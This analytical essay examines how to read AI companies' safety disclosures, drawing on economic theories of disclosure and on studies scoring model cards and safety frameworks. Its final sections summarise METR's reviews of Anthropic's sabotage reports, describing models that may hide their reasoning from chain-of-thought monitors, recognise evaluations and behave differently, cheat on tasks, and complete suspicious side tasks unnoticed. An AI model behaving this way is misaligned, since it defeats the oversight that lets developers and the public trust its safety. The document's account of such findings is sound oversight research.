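Inconclusive tests can also let a developer hide bad results. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller whose tests occasionally fail to give an answer announces good results and says nothing about bad ones, so buyers can't tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive test. A developer could do the same even if everyone knew it had run the test. Companies could remedy this by reporting inconclusive tests as well.

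Jung and Kwon suggested a way to identify managers who have withheld information. If investors learn bad news from elsewhere, and the managers then reveal that things are less bad than investors feared, the managers had probably been withholding that information. In the example with *p* at 0.5, a company with a result of 0.3 stays silent. If an incident then shows readers that the model's safety is at most 0.5, the cutoff for disclosure drops to about 0.21 and the company will want to publish its 0.3. So when a developer responds to an incident with a mildly reassuring test result, readers should check whether the test predates the incident.

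These models leave some behaviour unexplained. In Smith's versions, disclosure doesn't change readers' estimates on average, because a company's gains from good results are offset by its losses from bad ones. If publishing costs anything, the company would like to commit to never publishing, but Anthropic did the opposite. Smith also notes that managers disclose bad news more often than the models can explain. They may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or they may fear lawsuits, and either motive could apply to an AI company.

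### Claims that nobody can check

The most important statements in a risk report are judgements, and outsiders can't check most of them. Economists call statements cheap talk when they can't be verified and making them has no direct consequences for the speaker. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that such statements can still be informative, but that the speaker in effect reveals only the broad range in which the truth lies.

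Suppose a company always wants readers to rate a model 0.1 safer than it is on a scale of 0 to 1, and its loss grows with the square of the gap between the rating it wants and the one readers give. It can credibly use two ratings, "unsafe" for anything below 0.3 and "safe" for anything above. A company whose model is at exactly 0.3 would like readers to believe 0.4. Readers would estimate 0.15 if told "unsafe" and 0.65 if told "safe", the midpoints of the two ranges. Both are equally far from 0.4, so the company has no reason to prefer either rating. With three ratings, the company would too often choose a higher one than the model deserved, and readers would learn to stop believing the distinctions. If the company wanted readers to overestimate safety by 0.25 or more, they could learn nothing from its ratings.

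This makes the coarse grades in AI reports look less evasive. If readers can't check a precise probability, its extra digits could be worthless to them. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and a change of grade like that is about as much as an unverifiable rating can convey, provided the boundary between the grades stays fixed.

How much readers can learn from the ratings also depends on how closely the company's interests match the public's. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* describes the two extremes. A speaker can communicate everything to a listener who wants the same thing, but nothing useful to one whose interests are directly opposed. AI developers fall between these extremes. Their executives don't want a catastrophe either, but they gain more than the public does from a release and bear only part of the risk.

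*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, and Grossman's apple market, where lying is impossible, at opposite ends of a range. A single AI report can contain statements from anywhere in that range. SB 53 makes it riskier for a company to misstate which safeguards were running, which moves those statements towards the apple market. But the law allows a defence for reasonable statements made in good faith, so a rating such as "low" remains much closer to cheap talk.

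### Signals that cost something

An action can be more convincing than a statement if the action would be too expensive for a company with something to hide. Michael Spence made this argument about education in 1973. Suppose employers would pay 1 to an ordinary worker and 2 to a talented one, but can't tell them apart. If a course costs an ordinary worker 1.5 in money and effort and a talented one only 0.75, the talented worker will take it to earn the extra 1 and the ordinary worker won't. Employers can then treat the diploma as evidence of talent, even if the course teaches nothing. If the course cost everyone 0.75, everyone would take it and the diploma would be useless to employers.

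An action is credible evidence of safety only if it burdens an unsafe company more than a safe one. A long system card takes a lot of work, but about as much for a dangerous model as for a safe one, so the effort doesn't show that the model is safe. A prize for anyone who breaks a model's safeguards is a better signal, because a company with weak safeguards would have to pay it repeatedly. Letting an auditor look anywhere and publish anything is better still, because it is low-risk mainly for companies with little to hide.

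A pause is harder to interpret, because a company that believes its next model is dangerous has more reason to delay than one that believes its model is safe. Anthropic's pause in November is therefore some evidence that its leaders take the risks seriously, but not much evidence that the models already on sale are safe.

Grossman proposed warranties for when buyers can't verify quality but can see whether the product fails. A lawyer who charges $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss doesn't have to explain his record to the client. In Grossman's model, buyers conclude that a seller who offers less than a full warranty is trying to mislead them. AI developers could similarly accept liability for ordinary failures, such as a coding agent damaging a customer's files. But no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, so a warranty wouldn't help with the risks that matter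 most in these reports. Grossman also assumed that the chance of failure depended only on the seller's quality, but misuse by a customer can also cause an AI failure.

Spence's theory is also hard to apply to AI because, as Grossman pointed out, it requires many competing sellers, and buyers who know from experience how signals relate to quality. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and the public has no record of catastrophes to compare with their signals.

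### Honest until it matters

Anthropic plans to publish risk reports for years, so it has a reputation to protect. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives they don't know. They can judge him only by what he does, so he benefits from being accurate and building up trust. Sobel also identified situations in which it is in that person's interest to "cash in on his reputation".

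An opportunistic company might lie in a report when it would gain more than the credibility it expects to lose. Suppose being believed is worth 1 unit per report, and the company values each future report 5% less than the one before. Its future credibility is then worth 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + ... = 19 units. If readers were certain to discover a lie, the company would lie only to gain more than 19 units. If they had an even chance of discovering it, the threshold would be 9.5. Now suppose a lie in any of its first twenty reports would have gained it only 2 or 3 units. It would have told the truth in all twenty, as an honest company would, so readers could not use that record to predict whether either company would lie to gain 50.

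In economic models of reputation, early trust-building typically comes before exploitation, as Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) note in applying the idea to sources of secret intelligence. This is worrying for AI because the stakes are likely to rise. A company would be more tempted than ever before to mislead in a report that decides whether it can release a model worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If it also expected that model to put it permanently ahead of its rivals, it might care less about whether people believed its next report.

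The threat of discovery is weaker when the facts are uncertain. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's work to people whose private information is unreliable. The public can't tell whether such a person's false announcement was a lie or an honest mistake, so he can mislead them repeatedly without ever being fully found out. Safety testing is very uncertain, so a company that rated a risk "low" could plausibly claim bad luck if the harm occurred, and usually no one could prove otherwise.

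Concern for reputation can also distort honest advice. In *Political Correctness*, a social scientist who isn't racist believes that affirmative action is an ill-conceived policy. She worries that saying so will make her look racist, and if she worries enough, her advice conveys no information. An AI company's safety staff could have a similar problem if they thought a model was harmless but feared that saying so would make them look reckless. Readers who knew this would discount their warnings.

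A reputation for keeping promises may be easier to judge than one for accurate risk ratings. *A reputation for honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) analyses players who announce their intended actions before they act. Such a player can become known for keeping its word, whatever it has promised. Safety frameworks and roadmaps are announcements of this kind, and outsiders can often see within a year whether the company did what it promised. Anthropic damaged its reputation for keeping promises when it dropped its pledge, and its dated safety goals are a way of rebuilding that reputation.

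### How far one report should move a reader

Bayes' rule can be used to estimate how much a single report should change a reader's mind. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is unsafe. Suppose also that safe models get a "low risk" report 95% of the time, and that unsafe models get one 85% of the time because the company's tests miss things and it has reasons to be optimistic. Out of 1,000 models, 760 of the 800 safe ones and 170 of the 200 unsafe ones would get a "low risk" report. A reader who sees one should therefore lower their estimate of the chance that the model is unsafe only slightly, from 20% to about 18% (170 out of 930).

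If an audit cut the 85% to 30%, only 60 unsafe models would get the good report, and the chance would fall to 60 out of 820, or about 7%. About ten unaudited reports would lower it as much, but only if their errors were independent. Errors in successive reports from one company are rarely independent, because the same blind spot can affect all of them. The gap that Anthropic found in its classifiers, for example, went unnoticed for eleven months.

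The unaudited company in this example is right 79% of the time. A company that rated every model "low risk" without testing anything would be right 80% of the time, since 80% of models are safe. Readers therefore need to know how often a dangerous model would have received a worse rating, not just how often a developer's ratings are correct. Companies have very few dangerous models with which to measure this. One solution is to give a company's testers models deliberately trained to behave dangerously and see how many they catch.

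An unfavourable report is more informative than a favourable one and deserves to be taken more seriously, even when readers don't trust its author. If the unaudited company rates a model as worse than low risk, the chance that the model is unsafe rises from 20% to 43%.

### Reports as ceremony

In all these models, the author decides what to tell readers and what to hide. Decoupling, an idea from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, doesn't require anyone to deceive. They argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many formal structures because society expects a responsible organisation to have them. When these structures get in the way of daily work, the organisation keeps the two separate, avoids inspecting the work too closely and relies on everyone's good faith. For example, a school might keep careful records of its teachers' qualifications but rarely look at what happens in the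 classroom.

A decoupled AI company could publish a report that was accurate except for implying that its findings had shaped the decision to release. This theory is hard to test from outside, because a company whose models are always just safe enough to release would look the same whether it followed its reports or ignored them. Decoupling also may not last, because people hired to write a report can gain influence, and executives who have to sign it may start to ask questions.

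Michael Power extended this scepticism to auditors in *The Audit Society* (1997), which described the spread of auditing through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s. Auditors often couldn't judge directly whether teaching or medical care was good, so they examined the organisation's own systems for controlling quality. Organisations responded by producing records that were easy to audit. Power called these audits "rituals of verification" because they reassured people whether or not anything had improved.

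This criticism applies to Anthropic's yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures. It also applies to the audit in the example above, which is useful only if the auditor can spot an unsafe model. If the auditor only confirms that the company ran its tests and signed the forms, unsafe models might still get a good report 85% of the time. Readers who trusted a good report would then put the chance that the model is unsafe at 7% instead of the correct 18%, and would be worse off than with no audit.

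The philosopher Onora O'Neill made a related argument about transparency in her 2002 Reith Lectures, published as *A Question of Trust*. She was concerned with whether people trust the right sources, rather than whether they trust more. Transparency reduces secrecy, but O'Neill thought deception was the greater threat to trust, and people can deceive one another in public. To place trust well, people need to be able to check what others tell them and to question those who say it. Large amounts of information that they can't assess may only confuse them. She also warned that people who expect their words to be published may be less frank.

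Most people will always rely on someone else's judgement rather than rerun a virology test themselves. Her argument allows this, provided they have good reason to think that this person can find faults and will report them. For AI reports, letting a few competent outsiders question the staff and repeat the tests is therefore more useful than publishing another hundred pages.

### What each theory predicts

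These theories predict different things about AI reports, and outsiders can look for many of them.

| Theory | What we should see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unravelling | Companies publish nearly all standard tests, including bad results, and readers punish omissions | Companies drop tests and customers don't react |
| Costly disclosure | Gaps are concentrated where details would help rivals | Gaps follow bad results, whatever their value to rivals |
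| Doubt about what the company knows | Promised tests have fewer gaps than optional ones, and old results surface after incidents | Promised results go missing just as often |
| Cheap talk | Companies are vague where nobody can check and precise where somebody can | Unverifiable ratings repeatedly match later evidence in fine detail |
| Costly signals | Companies with better safeguards accept liability, bounties and open-ended audits that others refuse | Careful and careless companies accept the same terms |
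| Reputation | Reports are candid when little is at stake, and later checks find the worst errors where most was at stake | Reports remain accurate when honesty is very expensive |
| Decoupling | Reports get longer while release decisions stay the same | Findings delay or cancel releases |
| Ritual verification | Reviewers check procedures and almost every company passes | Reviewers find serious faults and companies have to fix them |
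| O'Neill's argument | Extra detail improves outsiders' judgements only if they can also check it | Outsiders judge better from longer reports that they can't check |

A single observation often fits more than one theory. If a test is missing from a report, the company might be protecting a trade secret, hiding a bad score or working from an old template. Comparing many reports would help distinguish these explanations, especially if several companies dropped the same test in the months when their models began to do badly on it. Internal emails and meeting notes are better for detecting decoupling, because they can show whether anyone read the report before choosing the release date.

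An honest company is hardest to distinguish from an opportunistic one that is still building its reputation, because both publish accurate reports and admit embarrassing mistakes. Readers can tell them apart only when a company has much to gain from a false report and readers have another way to learn the truth.

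## What studies of the documents find

Researchers have tested some of these predictions by reading the reports and scoring them. The documents they studied range from short cards for free models to system cards of more than 200 pages. The studies find that companies publish plenty of test results but much less of the information readers need to check them. A false statement usually earns as many points as a true one, so a high score shows only that a company has written something down.

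### How much the companies disclose

The longest-running score is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team from Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched in 2023. The researchers score each company's public disclosures on 100 indicators, from how it built its model to how customers use it. In the first edition, the top scores ranged from 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025.

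The average fell partly because the test changed. The researchers added indicators and made several old ones stricter, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). They also scored four of the 13 companies for the first time. Two of these, xAI and the image company Midjourney, got 14 points each, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Without those two, the average would have been about 46, so they account for less than a third of the drop.

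The index also reflects how much effort companies put into reporting. Those that prepare their own report for the researchers score considerably higher, so a low score can mean either that a company is hiding something or that it didn't prepare a report. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking, below firms such as IBM that sell mainly to businesses. The researchers suggest that the five want to avoid a low score but see little benefit in a high one. In Grossman's apple market, by contrast, each seller would try to disclose more than the others.

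The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades what companies do as well as what they publish. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. For the summer edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Meta's grade rose from the previous winter, while those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell.

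The top three companies each got their best grade for sharing information. Anthropic earned a B+ for that and a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. But the experts chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. The information-sharing grade also depends on whether a company answered the institute's survey and endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, so a company that published everything about its models could still lose marks for not endorsing the statement.

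### What the safety frameworks promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve considerably without developing new practices. All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept.

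Stelling and colleagues gave points for written commitments, whether or not the company kept them. Their criteria build on a 2025 proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on this study. The low scores therefore partly measure how far the companies are from one group's idea of good practice.

Several companies have revised their frameworks since then. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions and checked whether the company's own announcement or changelog explained what had changed. Eight revisions by six companies came with such an account, and they contained 392 material changes. For 64% of the changes, the account did not tell readers which commitment had changed and in which direction, though for about half of these it mentioned the general subject. Google DeepMind, for example, defined a threshold using the example of AI research moving at twice its 2020–2024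 pace. It later replaced this with a pace substantially above "historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

About three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies did not identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. But they also added 173 commitments, so additions and strengthened commitments together slightly outnumbered all other changes.

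The gap between 70% and 52% fits poorly with the theory that companies stay silent to protect secrets, because both versions of a framework are public and a rival could find changes missing from the changelog by comparing them. Zhu thinks the pattern fits decoupling better, but does not claim that companies concealed changes deliberately. One weakness of the evidence is that the comparison includes only 54 strengthenings. Another is that Zhu did the first round of coding with help from Anthropic's Claude and checked it with other Claude models, and no second person coded the changes independently.

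Anthropic has the best record of marking up its revisions. It published a fully marked-up text for five of the seven, but not for the largest, the February 2026 rewrite. Readers could not properly identify 58 of that rewrite's 86 material changes from Anthropic's account of it. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its pledge to pause, but did not mention dropping a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

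### What the test reports leave out

*From Claims to Compliance*, which Mahule presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, used a three-point scale to rate how well AI documentation supported 412 of its claims. Of these claims, 38.1% were well supported and 20.1% had no real support. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% without real support. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford testing project, so the figures don't describe the long system cards that the largest developers publish.

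In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 reports on leading models from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outside testers, on how fully they described the circumstances of the tests. On a scale from 0 to 2, the reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what the testers examined, but only 0.35 for describing the testers' access and resources and 0.15 for explaining who had chosen and paid them. These omissions matter because a tester with two days and a restricted model may miss problems that another with two months would find. Staufer and colleagues judged the reporting, not the tests, so a report that disclosed it had no independent review and explained why could get full marks for that item.

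*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a 2026 report by the research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results, because these depended on private testing methods, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. Anthropic was more open than OpenAI and Google about how its models compared with competitors' and about whether its models had seen test answers during training, although it had stopped giving some details about test answers.

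Simula's sharpest criticism is of how the card presents its findings. The card included a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, but placed it beneath a reassuring headline. Milgrom's customer, who takes in only a few facts, would miss it. Simula found comparable problems in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. These are judgements about tone and emphasis rather than numerical measurements, and another reader might find the same headline fair. The ratio is also hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since a sevenfold increase could be from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%.

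McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, turned complaints like these into a 28-item reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. The items include the number of questions, the exact model version, the scores of human experts, and what result would have shown the company's conclusion to be wrong. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed of their time. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 applicable items for any test, even counting partial credit, and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

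Two of the gaps changed what a reader would conclude. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress, but it had used an easier format in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, which developed the test, asked for all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

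Developers can choose from several other standards, including *EvalCards* (2025), and share little vocabulary. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined a sample of documentation that included 100 Hugging Face cards. They counted 947 different section names, and 97 of these headed information on how to use a model.

### Is the tested model the one on sale?

A company can change a model, its filters or its hidden instructions after release and keep the same product name. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine companies on 29 questions about such changes. Seven of the nine published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their questions was the one in the report. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

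Anthropic came closest to linking its test results to the model customers use. It states in its card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran its tests on the final released version, which customers can call by a fixed name. However, some of the dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so a more exact link is technically possible. Users would still have to trust the host to report the code honestly.

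Outsiders who want to run their own tests may also need legal advice, because six of the nine companies have terms of service that either forbid benchmarking or restrict competitive use in ways that could cover it.

### Checking one claim

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a score of 0.81 on a long virology task and says 0.80 is notable. To check that the model passed that mark, a reader would need the threshold, the number of trials, the model version, a human baseline and the prompts.

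The card states the threshold, but readers also need the number of trials to judge how far luck could explain a margin of 0.01. If 0.81 was the share of correct answers to 100 independent questions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.73 to 0.89, so the model's true score could easily be below the threshold. Anthropic would need about 5,900 questions to measure the score to within 0.01. For the card's other virology score, 0.87, the lower end of the interval with 100 questions would be just above the threshold.

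The card gives some of the information readers need about which version was tested. Much of the testing used a model without safeguards, which is the right choice for measuring what someone could do after getting past them. But readers would also need to know whether the score came from one version or was the best of several, as some of the Opus 4.7 results were. Suppose Anthropic tested five versions that all had a true score of 0.78, with a standard error of 0.04. The highest of the five results would average about 0.83, which is above the threshold even though every version's true score was below it. This error would at least be on the side of caution.

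Anthropic set the 0.80 threshold itself, so readers need a human baseline to judge whether that score is impressive. They also need the prompts to judge whether the testers drew out the model's best performance. Anthropic has good reason to keep most virology prompts private, but one harmless example would help readers judge whether the task needs laboratory skill or only recall. Reed and colleagues found neither an example question nor a full account of the prompting in any of the three reports from 2025.

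More precision would hardly have changed the verdict on this claim, because Anthropic treated the model as having the lower-level "CB-1" capabilities anyway. It would matter more for the conclusion that the model fell short of "CB-2", the ability to replace rare experts, because underestimating the model there would be dangerous.

### Whether the reports are improving

System cards have become far longer, but not more informative on every topic. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that companies reported on their models' social impacts less often and in less detail over successive releases, especially on environmental costs and bias, the original focus of model cards. Reporting on dangerous capabilities has clearly expanded, but none of these studies applies the same checklist to several years of it, so it is uncertain whether readers can check more of it than before.

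*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. It found a model card for 498 and specific safety information for 376. Downloads were almost unrelated to how much the cards covered safety and related topics. If users punished omissions, as the theory of unravelling requires, the better-documented models should have been more popular. However, the paper measured coverage by counting keywords, which can't distinguish a thorough safety test from a stock warning.

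### Late and missing reports

In 2025, several companies published safety documents late or not at all. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25 and published a short model card three weeks later. The fuller report that Reed and colleagues scored dates from June 27. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI published a draft safety framework in February, promised a final one within three months and missed the deadline. The next version in Zhu's collection is from August. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published the model card a month later.

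A late report is worth less even if it is complete. By the time it appears, customers have already decided whether to use the model, and the company would be embarrassed to publish a result that warranted withdrawing the model.

In May 2025 OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a website with current scores on tests such as resistance to jailbreaks, and published GPT-4.1's results there. The company promised to update the site periodically but set no interval, so readers can't tell whether an update is overdue. OpenAI does correct the cards on its Deployment Safety Hub, as it did for GPT-6 Astra, but a correction helps only readers who notice it. Zhu found nine cases in which companies replaced a framework file without giving the new text a new version label, and two of these included material changes.

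Since January 2026, large developers have risked a fine in California if they omit a release report. Anthropic's second risk report appeared within the promised six months. Companies have been less reliable about explaining revisions. Zhu found no public account of any of xAI's revisions, including one in June 2026 with 44 material changes. California's law requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a "material modification" to a framework but doesn't define the term.

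### Do the scores reward length?

Some scoring methods would reward a company for lengthening its reports, which is easier than making its models safer. Mamirov and colleagues had language models search public sources and judge how fully those sources covered each topic. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, in the same month that the Transparency Index gave xAI 14 out of 100. In Mamirov and colleagues' scheme, a general overview of the model is worth three points and the results of red-teaming are worth one.

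More detailed methods are harder to game. Reed and colleagues scored each test separately, so a company would gain nothing by adding fifty poorly described ones. Zhu found that the share of changes readers could not identify had a weak negative correlation with the length of the changelog (−0.24) and a stronger one with its number of separate items (−0.58). Both figures are rough because they are based on only eight revisions.

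The rankings also differ because they measure different things. The table compares the Future of Life Institute's grades with Abraham and Bucknall's scores for disclosing versions and changes.

| Company | Overall safety grade | Information-sharing grade | Disclosure of versions and changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | 54% |
| OpenAI | C | B- | 62% |
| Google | C | B- | 49% |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | 22% |
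| xAI | F | D | 41% |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | 41% |
| Mistral | F | D- | 41% |

A company can usually find a ranking in which it does well. Cohere, whose terms of service forbid benchmarking, got the lowest score from Stelling and colleagues for its safety framework but came second of nine for disclosing versions and changes.

### Dangerous and commercially sensitive details

Developers reply that they leave out some details to keep them from attackers and competitors. Brundage and colleagues call the problem of informing attackers the "transparency-security trade-off". McCaslin and colleagues also accept this trade-off, and recommend that companies leave dangerous details out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. Reed and colleagues were willing to give credit for such statements.

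This defence applies to only a small part of what the studies found missing. A terrorist would learn nothing useful from the number of trials, the margin of error or who paid the testers, and a competitor would learn very little. Haste probably explains more of the gaps, since developers write these reports on tight commercial schedules. Each of the three reports from 2025 included useful details that the other two left out, so companies could probably fill many of the gaps by copying one another.

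## What outside reviewers found in Anthropic's reports

A checklist can show that a company reported a test, but seldom whether the test supports the company's conclusion. Judging that takes a reviewer who knows the subject and can question the company. METR reviewed Anthropic's reports in this way three times between October 2025 and May 2026. Each time it agreed with Anthropic's risk rating but criticised some of the reasoning. In May it also said the evidence in the report was too weak to justify the rating.

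### The pilot review of October 2025

Anthropic first tried the format on sabotage, meaning harmful actions, such as tampering with safety research, that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk from the company's models in summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". They argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

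METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR conducted its review. Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft on August 20, 2025, and later a draft of its own internal review and samples of data from its alignment tests. METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its assessment depended on and asked the company to confirm each one. For example, it asked whether Anthropic had trained the model in a way that would conceal a dangerous capability, and whether anyone had seen the model deliberately do badly on a test. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers. It also arranged to interview employees who had not seen the answers, but had completed only one interview before publishing. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

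The checklist exposed one mistake. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Anthropic reads that reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and a model penalised in training for revealing them may learn to leave them out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Nobody could have found the mistake by reading the published text. But METR relied on Anthropic to investigate honestly, and it couldn't verify some other answers, such as the company's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into newer models.

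METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about hidden reasoning. It thought Opus 4 might have learned to act on bad aims without writing anything down, so monitoring its chain of thought would miss them. It also thought Anthropic had given too much weight to an experiment in which auditors caught models that the company had deliberately trained to misbehave. The misbehaviour was so common and easy to trigger that METR was not surprised the auditors found it.

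An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of those 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 no longer appeared. Anthropic had addressed many of the original issues by changing its report and some by explaining itself to METR. METR also confirmed that the redactions were small, clearly marked and reasonable on balance, which a reader of the public version could not have established alone.

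### Two versions of the March 2026 review

Anthropic published its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, late on February 10, 2026, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). METR formally began its review the next day. It sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later, and Anthropic revised the report by March 3. METR reviewed both versions and recommended that readers use its review of the first, because it covers the report as METR originally received it. The revision removed two significant issues and six minor ones. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had not stated clearly and in testable terms which abilities a model would need for sabotage.

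METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* describes two major disagreements that remained. The first was over "evaluation awareness", where a model recognises a test and may behave differently as a result. METR expected that Opus 4.6 could recognise many of Anthropic's artificial scenarios, so good behaviour in them was weak evidence. It also knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed. In its own tests of how long a task the models could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. METR said it was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the tests.

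METR's other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It then told METR in private correspondence that the experiments had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

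### The survey of sixteen employees

METR's third review covered one section of Anthropic's first regular Risk Report, from February 2026. In that section, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low" because Opus 4.6 was not close to being able to do all the work involved in research.

By then Anthropic's automated tests could no longer show this. The model had reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks in one internal suite. On another it scored 0.613, and Anthropic would have needed a score below 0.6 to rule out that the model was equal to an entry-level researcher. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and thought the pace had been steady, but it had "low confidence" in that. The rating therefore depended mainly on a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 technical employees whether, within three months and with better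 supporting software, the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of the participants "believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

In the first round of answers, three employees had said this was likely, and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. However, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows that only four changed their answers to "unlikely". The fifth never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted that person as a "no" because they "was clearly answering something different".

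The survey's wording also favoured low answers. In the opening line, Anthropic told employees that it would use the survey to rule a higher danger level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Following up only with the five was also one-sided, since some of the other eleven may have misread the question in the opposite direction. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It found no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but thought people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey.

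### Why "under 50%" does not mean "very low"

The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have chosen the same answer. Anthropic would have reported the same result even if all 16 employees had privately believed the chance was 45%.

The table shows the average chance implied by the answers under three assumptions about what employees meant by "under 50%". It counts "already possible" as 100% and "likely" as 75%. The last column treats all 16 final answers as "under 50%", as Anthropic did.

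| What "under 50%" meant | Average of the first answers | Average after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27% | 1% |
| 25% | 44% | 25% |
| 49% | 60% | 49% |

Only the top right figure could reasonably count as very low, and it holds only if everyone who chose the lowest answer was almost certain and the follow-up introduced no bias. Surveying more people in the same way wouldn't help, because 1,600 answers of "under 50%" would be just as ambiguous as 16. METR recommended adding an option such as "under 1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

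A larger sample would help with a different problem, how well the 16 represented their colleagues. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and all 16 had firmly said no, as many as 17% of the technical staff could have disagreed, at the usual 95% confidence level. That figure would give readers little idea of how likely the employees were to be right. METR doubted that people could judge the matter well, because of its experience with randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity. The survey also gives some reason for doubt, since Anthropic reported that the employees' estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

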